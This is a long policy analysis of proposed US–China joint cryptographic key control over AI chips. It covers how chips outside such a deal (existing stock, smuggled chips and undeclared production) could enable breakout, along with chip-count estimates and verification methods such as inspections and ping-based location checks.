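# AI chips outside joint US–China key control: how the existing stock and undeclared production could let one side break out of a deal

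## What jointly held keys would control, and which chips they would miss

Joint key custody is a proposed form of arms control for artificial intelligence. AI chips under such a deal would accept new firmware, usage rules or operating licences only if both the United States and China had signed them, so neither government could loosen the rules for itself. No such deal exists. Researchers have described in some detail how a chip could check for several governments' signatures, but joint keys could not control chips that lack this check. Millions of those chips are already running in data centres, and either country could later make more in secret.

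### How a chip checks a signature

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend are examples. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips, linked together and running for weeks or months. They are expensive physical objects made in a small number of factories, so they are easier to count and control than software.

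Firmware is the software that starts a chip and runs beneath all its other software. It sets clock speeds, manages memory and opens the links to neighbouring chips before any user's program loads. Anyone who can replace the firmware can change what the hardware does, so chip makers sign it.

Signing uses a pair of keys, which are very large, mathematically related numbers. The maker keeps the private key secret. To sign a file, the maker computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes) and combines it with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone can use the public key to check that a signature fits a file, but it gives them no practical way to forge one. The factory stores the public key, or a hash of it, where nobody can rewrite it, for example in microscopic fuses that it blows once. Each time the chip starts, a small fixed program on it uses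 that key to check the firmware's signature.

An ordinary chip of this kind loads a file *m* with signature *s* only if

Verify(maker's public key, *m*, *s*) = true.

Under joint custody the condition would become

Verify(US public key, *m*, *s*₁) = true **and** Verify(Chinese public key, *m*, *s*₂) = true.

With one valid signature and one missing, the condition fails and the file does not load.

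### Two governments, two signatures

A real chip would need more than a second key, because its owner has physical access to it and may be a government with good laboratories. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British research funder ARIA, proposes placing a second processor, called a guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both processor and chip. If someone tries to open it, the device wipes its secret keys and can also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

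The guarantee processor's firmware can enforce rules. For example, it could cap the total computation in a training run, restrict where the chip operates, or require a current licence for any job above a certain size. It can also report what the chip has been doing and add its own signature to the report.

*Part III* of the same series (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how a group of states could control those rules together. The procedure allows any number of "approvers". With two, it would run as follows.

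1. The factory writes both governments' public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. Each government keeps its own private key.
2. Negotiators agree on a rule, and engineers write it into a firmware update that carries an expiry date.
3. Each government inspects the update and signs it.
4. The chip's owner installs it. The guarantee processor verifies both signatures and rejects the update if either is missing or false.
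5. Before the expiry date, which Aarne and Petrie put at three months in their example, the governments sign a successor. If none arrives, the device locks or falls back to a restrictive set of baseline rules.

The expiry date matters as much as the signatures, because without it an owner who disliked a new rule could keep running the old firmware indefinitely. The device also has to block rollback, the reinstallation of an earlier version that both governments once signed. Otherwise, an owner could install the new rule, prove that he had done so, and then secretly return to the old version.

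Operating licences work in a similar way but on a smaller scale. Each licence is a signed, dated permission for a particular chip to run. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip licensed, so all of them would have to agree to switch it off. Strict joint custody requires both governments' signatures for licences too. Either government could then let the licences on the other's chips lapse by withholding its signature, which is an obvious source of disputes.

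Neither side would have much reason to trust a guarantee processor the other designed. One remedy is an open design that experts from both countries review line by line. Another is to fit two guarantee processors, one from each side, and have the device lock whenever their outputs differ. This second option costs more and still needs an enclosure that both sides trust.

Inspectors would also have to confirm that factories had built the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie propose exhaustively testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a factory slips *n* doctored chips into production and inspectors sample a share *p* of all chips, the chance that the sample includes at least one doctored chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of one in a thousand, that chance is about 10% for a hundred doctored chips, 63% for a thousand and above 99% for five thousand. Sampling is therefore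 likely to catch cheating on the scale of a large training cluster but likely to miss a handful of chips. A handful can still do harm, since a single compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model from the protected system.

None of this hardware is ready for a treaty. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules.

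### The chips that the keys would miss

A governed chip has hardware that enforces or reports what the jointly held keys require. An ungoverned chip works just as well, but the keys cannot control it because a factory made it before the deal or outside it.

The existing stock is the larger problem at the start. An H100 sold in 2023 has no guarantee processor beside it, no hardware to hold the two governments' keys, and no firmware that expires every three months. Whatever the two governments signed, the chip would keep running its existing firmware until it wore out. Engineers might retrofit some of these chips, but only those that owners made available. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that when such a system first came into use, almost all the world's AI computing capacity would be outside it.

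Jointly held keys would also miss chips from undeclared production, because a secret factory would leave out the signature check. Cryptography can't prevent this, and Aarne and Petrie concede that no mechanism would stop a country with its own chip industry from going back to chips without the protections. They propose the usual arms control safeguards, such as registers of factories and manufacturing equipment, random inspections and intelligence work.

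The pre-deal stock matters less over time because nobody can add to it, its chips fail, and newer ones outclass them. Undeclared production starts from nothing but can grow for as long as a hidden factory line keeps running. A deal could therefore become more or less secure after its first year, depending on how well each side can monitor the other's factories.

If a government reports that ten thousand chips have gone missing in transit, the report may be honest, or the chips may be in a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". Their solution for governed chips is that both sides verifiably decline to renew the licences, so the chips stop working wherever they are. This would not stop ungoverned chips, which run without licences.

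A deal would probably exempt gaming processors from joint key control as well. The best of them are not dramatically weaker than data-centre chips for AI work, but Aarne and Petrie would leave them out, arguing that recalling them is impractical and that no state or large company could buy them in bulk without attracting attention.

How much chips outside joint control matter depends on the deal's purpose. If the aim is to show that certain known data centres follow safety rules, chips elsewhere matter little. A ban on training models above a certain size anywhere is much more vulnerable, because one sufficiently large hidden cluster would defeat it. Joint custody makes most sense for deals like this ban, where each side accepts limits on its own chips in return for limits on the other's.

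### Breakout

A government can use ungoverned chips against the deal in two ways. Covert breakout means secretly breaking the deal with undeclared chips. Overt breakout means openly leaving the deal and immediately putting declared ungoverned chips to prohibited use. Breakout time is how long the government takes to reach a prohibited capability, such as a model above the agreed limit, after deciding to cheat or leave. The terms come from nuclear arms control, where breakout time usually means how long a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb.

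The danger of covert breakout depends on how quickly the other side detects it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a prohibited training run on hidden chips took eight months. The other government would have three months to respond before the run finished if inspectors typically needed five months to find such a cluster, and no time if they needed ten. In overt breakout, everyone knows from the first day and the chips may already be in working data centres, so the danger depends on how quickly the other side can catch up.

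Joint keys can slow the honest side's response in that second race. Once one side has broken out, the other's governed chips are still bound by the old rules, and lifting those rules properly requires the signature of the government that has just cheated. Aarne and Petrie make a related point about agreements that chips enforce automatically. A state that secretly gets around the restrictions can gain a longer lead, because its rival needs time to free its own hardware. Under an agreement that only verifies behaviour, the rival can respond as soon as it detects the breach, but both sides then hold a great deal of unrestricted computing power, and the race that follows may be very fast. Under joint custody, a stock of ungoverned chips would let the honest side respond sooner, which is one reason a government might want to keep some and its rival might object.

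### What the two governments have agreed so far

As of early December 2026, the United States and China talk about AI regularly but have agreed to nothing like shared control of hardware. At a May summit in Beijing, they decided to open a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to a commerce ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

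Later that month the two governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their official texts, as given in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November, but neither appears to have reported that it took place.

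Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails" for AI. It remains unclear what these would be. Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention chips or keys. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

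A day later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of 28 November, neither side had explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

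Joint custody is a long way off. Shared keys would require each government to open its chip designs, factories and data centres to its main rival, whereas a channel for incidents only requires somebody to answer a message. Washington also tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, as BigGo Finance reported. Such limits give Beijing more reason to build up its own production, and a future deal would then require monitoring two large chip industries.

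### What a judge of the deal would have to decide

Whether a key-sharing deal could survive the chips outside it depends on eight questions. The early answers feed the later ones.

1. How many AI chips does each side have, and how far can the other side trust the figure?
2. How many of them could the two governments bring under control, by retrofitting them or by moving them into declared facilities?
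3. How long would the remaining ungoverned chips stay useful?
4. Could either side make new chips without the other noticing?
5. Could inspectors and intelligence agencies find a hidden cluster, and how soon?
6. What could a cheater do with the chips that escaped all of this, and what would the breakout time be?
7. Would either side then expect to gain by cheating or by walking out?
8. Which terms in the deal would make that gain smaller?

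## Counting the chips each side already has

A deal would begin with a baseline declaration, in which each government states how many AI chips it has and where they are. Neither has published one, so the best figures are researchers' estimates from company accounts, customs records and court cases. These suggest that US companies owned at least three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies owned between 5% and 10%. The US estimate is fairly reliable, but the Chinese one depends on how many chips smugglers brought in, and the high end of the leading smuggling estimate is five times the low end.

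### Chips or H100-equivalents

Counts usually start from *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch converts the revenue that Nvidia and other suppliers report into numbers of chips, then allots the chips to buyers using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI treaties, takes a world total of 20.2 million chips from this work. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to named companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese buyers and 3.36 million to everybody else.

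Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents (H100e), a measure of computing capacity in which one Nvidia H100 counts as one. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100e. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world's capacity, which also implies a total of about 20 million.

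Epoch converts each chip to H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing the chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. An H20, which Nvidia weakened so it could be sold legally in China, counts as 0.15.

Inspectors, however, count chips rather than H100e. ChinaTalk's figures for China's legal imports add up to nearly 2 million chips but only about 460,000 H100e, because three-quarters of the chips are H20s. The H20 also has so much memory bandwidth that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. H100e is therefore a sensible unit for a deal that limits training, but a poor one for a deal that limits how many copies of a model a country can run.

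These totals are also a year old. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity that suppliers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the stock at the start of the year, so the world total has probably passed 40 million. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a declaration six months out of date would miss more than a third of it.

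### Owner, location and legal origin

Ownership is the best documented of the three. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held some 14.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 71% of the total. Nearly all the rest of the traced 15.7 million belongs to the cloud company CoreWeave, with about 850,000, and Elon Musk's xAI, with about 550,000. China's 1.12 million consists of roughly 700,000 from Huawei, 400,000 from official Nvidia sales and a little from AMD.

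Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the 3.36 million that belong to others. These owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies, national computing projects outside the United States, and firms such as Tesla. The total leaves out unsold stock. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales, and a baseline declaration would have to cover that inventory too.

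Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, based on customs records, that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave 75% and 15%, but only for the large systems in its dataset, so the two results do not show a decline in either country's share. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese computing systems as lower bounds, because coverage is thin and the infrastructure is opaque.

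Inspectors would need to know the chips' addresses as well as the countries they are in. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced only 15% of the 20.2 million to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

ChinaTalk sorted the capacity available to Chinese companies by how they obtained it:

| Source of capacity | Median (H100e) | Likely range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
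| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing that Chinese models would need, also came to about 2.8 million. Because the ranges are so wide, the agreement adds only a little confidence in the figure.

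Chips that Chinese companies use abroad are easy to count twice. When ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses an Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, Epoch has already counted the chips under Oracle. A key-sharing deal should also count them under Oracle, with Malaysia as their location and ByteDance listed separately as the user, because Washington could order Oracle to cut off ByteDance if China openly left the deal.

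Chips that a Chinese company owns should count as China's wherever they are. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire found no evidence of a large cluster outside China that a Chinese company both owned and operated, so Chinese companies may own few chips abroad.

Negotiators would still want the list of users, since a customer could break the rules on rented chips until somebody noticed. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use this capacity for large training runs, because long distances cause delays. That seems too confident, since the heaviest traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same cluster, and the distance to the customer matters much less.

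Official figures will need the same care with units. According to a reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article, a Chinese government speech put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is a million billion arithmetic operations). That is about 1.6 million H100e if the conversion uses the H100's speed at 16-bit arithmetic, which is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only 800,000 if it uses the 8-bit speed.

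### How many chips smugglers brought in

The United States has banned exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chips smuggled into China are the hardest part of the stock to count, because their paperwork lists an owner in another country.

The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch built one model of chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and another of chips on sale in China, then combined the results.

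The diversion model begins with publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025. These total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nine-tenths of that capacity. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could catalogue only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites.

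Epoch lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raised the total to account for undiscovered smuggling, assuming a detection rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of about 25%. A note in the same report gives the top of the range as 60%. The detection rate is the weakest number in the model because nobody has measured it for AI chips, and Epoch relied on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud to choose it. The model's median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

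For the resale model, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for bigger dealers between April and July 2025, when a US ban on the H20 pushed buyers towards the black market, and added a margin for buyers who arranged their own imports. The resulting median is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch gave the diversion model more weight in the blend because court cases supply specific quantities.

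Two earlier estimates are lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk counted those chips as 140,000 H100e and added its own estimate for 2025. Epoch converts the CNAS figure to only 103,000 H100e, because about a third of the chips were older A100s.

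| Estimate | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The intervals overlap almost entirely, but they provide less support for one another than independent estimates would. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch's resale model uses CNAS's method and some of its inputs. All three estimates are also sensitive to the latest scandal. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

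Trade data provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers, it would amount to roughly 140,000 to 180,000 H100e through Malaysia alone, at the prices in Epoch's smuggling cases.

Epoch describes its 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips as roughly a third of China's total. That total is larger than the ownership figure of 1.12 million, which leaves smuggled chips out. Adding them brings China's stock to 1.78 million H100e, of which 37% is smuggled. ChinaTalk also counts about 200,000 H100e from smaller Chinese chip makers, which Epoch's ownership data omit. Including these lowers the smuggled share to a third.

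Including smuggled chips raises China's share of the world total from 5.5% to nearly 10%, in line with Epoch's count from customs records. The total itself hardly changes, because Nvidia had already recorded those chips as sales to other buyers.

### How many chips Huawei has made

Estimates of Huawei's output for 2025 differ by a factor of four. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans put the number at 300,000 to 400,000, according to McGuire. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated 805,000 and rejected 200,000 as far too low. Epoch's estimate is now 800,000.

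McGuire credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. But in the SemiAnalysis report, a figure of that size appears as a forecast for 2026 if Huawei had only Chinese-made memory.

Stockpiled parts explain much of the disagreement. An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in breach of export controls. China also bought 13 million stacks of foreign memory, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Estimates based only on the capacity of Chinese factories leave out chips assembled from these parts. But a count of dies alone overstates how many chips China can assemble if memory runs short.

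Huawei can also change its designs. Patel and colleagues expected it to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign memory. Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. About half of them probably use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can supply in quantity. A useful declaration would therefore have to list dies and memory stacks as well as finished chips, even if there were no secret factories.

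Converting Huawei's chips to H100e also introduces error. ChinaTalk's figures put a 910C at 0.77 of an H100 on paper, but McGuire cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that it performs 60% as well. Across the 650,000 chips ChinaTalk counts, the difference is about 110,000 H100e.

### What a counting error does to a deal

The damage from a miscount depends on how deep the cuts go. Suppose a deal removes a share *r* of the chips that inspectors know about, whether by destroying them, locking them up or fitting them with joint keys. If the count has missed a share *m* of the true stock, the share left over is

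*m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*).

If *r* is 90% and *m* is 5%, the share of the stock that remains is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145, or about 15% instead of the 10% the negotiators intended. The same error would hardly matter in a deal meant to remove half the stock, since 52.5% would remain instead of 50%. In a deal meant to remove 99%, nearly 6% would remain instead of 1%.

The margin of error in counting China's chips may be much larger than 5%. If Beijing declared the official 1.12 million H100e and left out 660,000 smuggled ones, the count would miss 37% of the true stock, and a 90% cut in declared chips would leave China with 43% of that stock. Washington would be very unlikely to accept such a declaration, but it would have to argue from an estimate whose high end is five times its low end.

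Beijing has the opposite difficulty, because even a small percentage error in counting US chips amounts to a large number of chips. Epoch traces 15.7 million H100e to US companies. Missing 5% of that would leave out 785,000 H100e, or 70% of what Chinese companies officially own. For Google's TPU chips alone, Epoch's interval runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e, a range wider than China's entire official stock. A deal that allowed both sides the same percentage error would therefore favour the United States.

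### How inspectors test a declaration

Inspectors can fairly easily check that declared chips exist. They choose serial numbers at random from the declaration and visit the building to find those chips. To learn whether the declaration is complete, they need a list that the declaring government does not control, such as a foreign supplier's sales records. They choose serial numbers from those records and ask the government to produce the chips. If 1% of the chips are missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip.

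Inspectors can also check whether the number of chips on site equals the number made and imported, minus those exported and scrapped. The comparison of Megaspeed's imports with Nvidia's catalogue was a small test of this kind, and it exposed a gap of about 50,000 processors without showing where they had gone. Owners could easily explain such gaps by claiming to have scrapped the missing chips, so they would have to keep dead chips or let inspectors watch their destruction.

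Site visits also have limits. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch lists the order's 2,400 chips among the smuggling cases.

These methods work best where the records are in third countries. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies (two South Korean and one American) make high-bandwidth memory. China could use Taiwanese and Korean records to test a US declaration without relying on Washington's word. The United States could check China's legal imports the same way, but the records for Ascend chips are mostly in China, and the diverted TSMC dies went through shell companies.

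Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their accounts on site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the early system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the rules. The strongest later system has had no known major failure.

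South Africa's declaration is the best-known success. The country had built six nuclear bombs and secretly dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991 and declaring its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors studied years of operating records from its enrichment plant, calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant should have produced, and compared the result with the declared stock. The figures did not match at first, and the inspectors needed more records and interviews to resolve the differences. In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk admitted that the bombs had existed and opened the weapons programme to inspection. The IAEA found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

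Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of US air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. An international operation removed and destroyed that stock, but the declaration was incomplete. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found traces of agents Syria had not listed, and Syria amended its declaration many times. In 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and UN and OPCW investigators attributed it to the Syrian government. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that there were more than a hundred suspected chemical weapons sites.

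South Africa had already given up its bombs, wanted the world to believe it, and kept records that inspectors could check against the physics of enrichment. Syria signed under duress and withheld some of what it had. A government that entered a key-sharing deal while planning to hold chips in reserve would behave more like Syria, and its factory records would be harder to check than South Africa's. Yield, the share of chips made that work, varies widely, and only the manufacturer knows it. A factory that reports a yield of 30% when it is really 40% can hide a quarter of its working chips.

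Aarne and Petrie are more optimistic, and expect that a census based on chip makers' records and government registries could fairly easily reach very high coverage. A small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips in large data centres and already keep records for export control. Inspectors would then make random visits to check that registered owners still had their chips and were not using them in undeclared clusters. Aarne and Petrie accept that governments could press companies to falsify records, and that no census could prove that a state had no secret data centre. But they still expect the uncounted computing capacity to shrink to the level of minor sources such as gaming processors.

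This is plausible for the United States, since seven companies own 78% of the world total. It is much less plausible for China, because smugglers evade export-control records. Beijing may not know how many smuggled chips Chinese companies hold, since selling them is legal in China. The companies would have good reason not to report them, because each serial number could lead US investigators back to a supplier. Staged deadlines could give Beijing time to find these chips, but a first Chinese declaration, even one made in good faith, might still miss hundreds of thousands of H100e.

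## Bringing chips already shipped under control

Strictly speaking, nobody can put a chip under the joint keys after it has left the factory, even if each government has a list of the other's chips. The chip's maker could issue firmware that imitates joint control, and engineers could attach new parts that both governments control, but the chip itself would still accept anything its maker signed. Inspectors could achieve more with simpler methods, such as counting declared chips, metering their electricity and checking that they stay off.

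### Why a deal cannot add its keys later

An H100 checks its firmware against keys that Nvidia fused onto the chip during manufacture, according to Ansari's 2026 review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The US and Chinese governments therefore cannot add their own keys to existing H100s under a later treaty.

Nvidia could partly bring shipped chips under joint control by signing new firmware that contains both governments' public keys and blocks large jobs without a licence from each. The chips would then look governed from the outside, but their start-up check would still require only Nvidia's signature, so Nvidia could replace the treaty firmware on its own. Rollback protection would not prevent this. It blocks firmware whose version number is too low, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains, but Nvidia could give the replacement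 a higher number.

Washington could order Nvidia to sign such a release, and Beijing could order Huawei to do the same for Ascend chips. Control would also be uneven, because Chinese companies own many Nvidia chips while US companies own almost no Huawei chips. In a crisis, Washington could unlock every Nvidia chip in America and leave those in China locked. Transferring the maker's private key to a joint body would help only if the maker could prove it had kept no copy, which is very hard because the key is a number and easy to copy.

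Owners can also refuse the update, since existing firmware never expires. An H100 can produce a signed report of the firmware it is running. Inspectors could use this report to confirm that a cooperative owner had installed the update, but they would learn nothing about chips that never produce one.

Nvidia also designed these chips' security for cloud companies that rent one machine to several customers, not to resist a government that holds the chips. A RAND study that Ansari cites found that this security does not protect the processor from physical attack. Ansari argues that even a state with a semiconductor laboratory could not edit the circuits of thousands of chips one by one, but that argument covers only the slowest attacks. Petrie and Aarne describe a cheaper attack, in which electrical interference during start-up can make some devices accept unsigned firmware, and Ansari thinks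 well-funded private groups could mount similar attacks with commercial tools. A leaked signing key would be worse still, because it would free every chip of the model that uses it from control.

Ansari therefore recommends tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof hardware. Inspectors could apply that standard to old chips by fitting seals, but they would have to check the seals repeatedly.

### Checking where a chip is

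Location is the most useful thing that many shipped chips could soon report. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a key that never leaves the hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance *d* from the server must satisfy

*d* ≤ *c*(*t* − *p*)/2,

where *c* is the speed of light, *t* the round-trip time and *p* the shortest time the chip needs to prepare its answer. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 km away, even if *p* is zero, and so cannot be in mainland China. Its owner can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key or defeating the chip's security in some other way.

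*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found this method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. On chips with suitable security features, it needs only new software. Ansari reports that the study estimated the cost at under $1 million over several years, with several dozen servers around the world.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways to detect diverted chips in 2026. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, summarised the results in an interview, Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). The team assessed whether physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by GPS, network layout or ping were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Across more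 than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Feldgoise warned, however, that pings have serious limitations and recommended inspections as a supplement.

The cost ranking may not hold under a treaty. CSET was studying how one government could catch smugglers with the help of its own country's chip makers. Under joint custody, the suspected cheater might be a state with good laboratories, and China would have to trust American firmware. Pings cannot pinpoint the building a chip is in, because delays in the network and the chip make the measurement imprecise. Inspectors would still need to visit, and the pings would mainly alert them when a declared chip had moved or stopped responding.

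Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, is already close to a tracking system. It lets customers monitor chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the software, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

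### The Chip Security Act

A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of diversion check for exported AI chips. As of 5 December 2026 it was close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed on 3 December, according to Faisal. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) also reported his support for the group of chip bills. Congress had not yet released the final text.

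The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Commerce could choose ping-based checks or settle for periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips out first.

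The industry disputes that the checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. His account is second-hand, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment, but it is consistent with the findings of IAPS and CSET.

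Even so, the act would do little for joint custody. It covers exports, but about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity is inside the United States. It would not bring in chips already smuggled into China, and it does not apply to Huawei's chips. It also does not require chips to stop working in the wrong place. According to *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defence of the bill, the text specifically avoids requiring a kill switch or geofencing.

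### Firmware and replacement parts

A firmware update is the least intrusive way to restrict what a shipped chip does. It could require a new licence every few months and slow the chip down if none arrived. Under one RAND proposal that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of its normal performance. Firmware could also limit the size of a job, because the H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips. But Ansari rates these counters as the weakest basis for metering a hostile owner's use, since Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

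The chip maker would have to write and sign the update, the owner would have to install it, and both governments would have to trust it. Petrie and Aarne point out that auditors would find it hard to check what firmware on a proprietary chip does. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, and Nvidia denied that there were any. American experts would be just as wary of firmware from Huawei. Google, Amazon, AMD and the smaller Chinese designers would each have to produce their own version, so the update would require half a dozen separate engineering projects.

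Replacing a part of the server offers stronger control, because a new part can contain both governments' keys from the day it is made. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing either the network card, which carries data between servers, or the management controller, which supervises the hardware and can restart it. A new network card could measure the traffic passing through it, or refuse to connect more than a permitted number of servers. Petrie and Aarne consider this design promising and think outside engineers might be able to build it without the chip maker's help. A third option is to add a monitoring device in a spare slot. It could read the chip's memory directly, but a skilled owner might feed it false readings.

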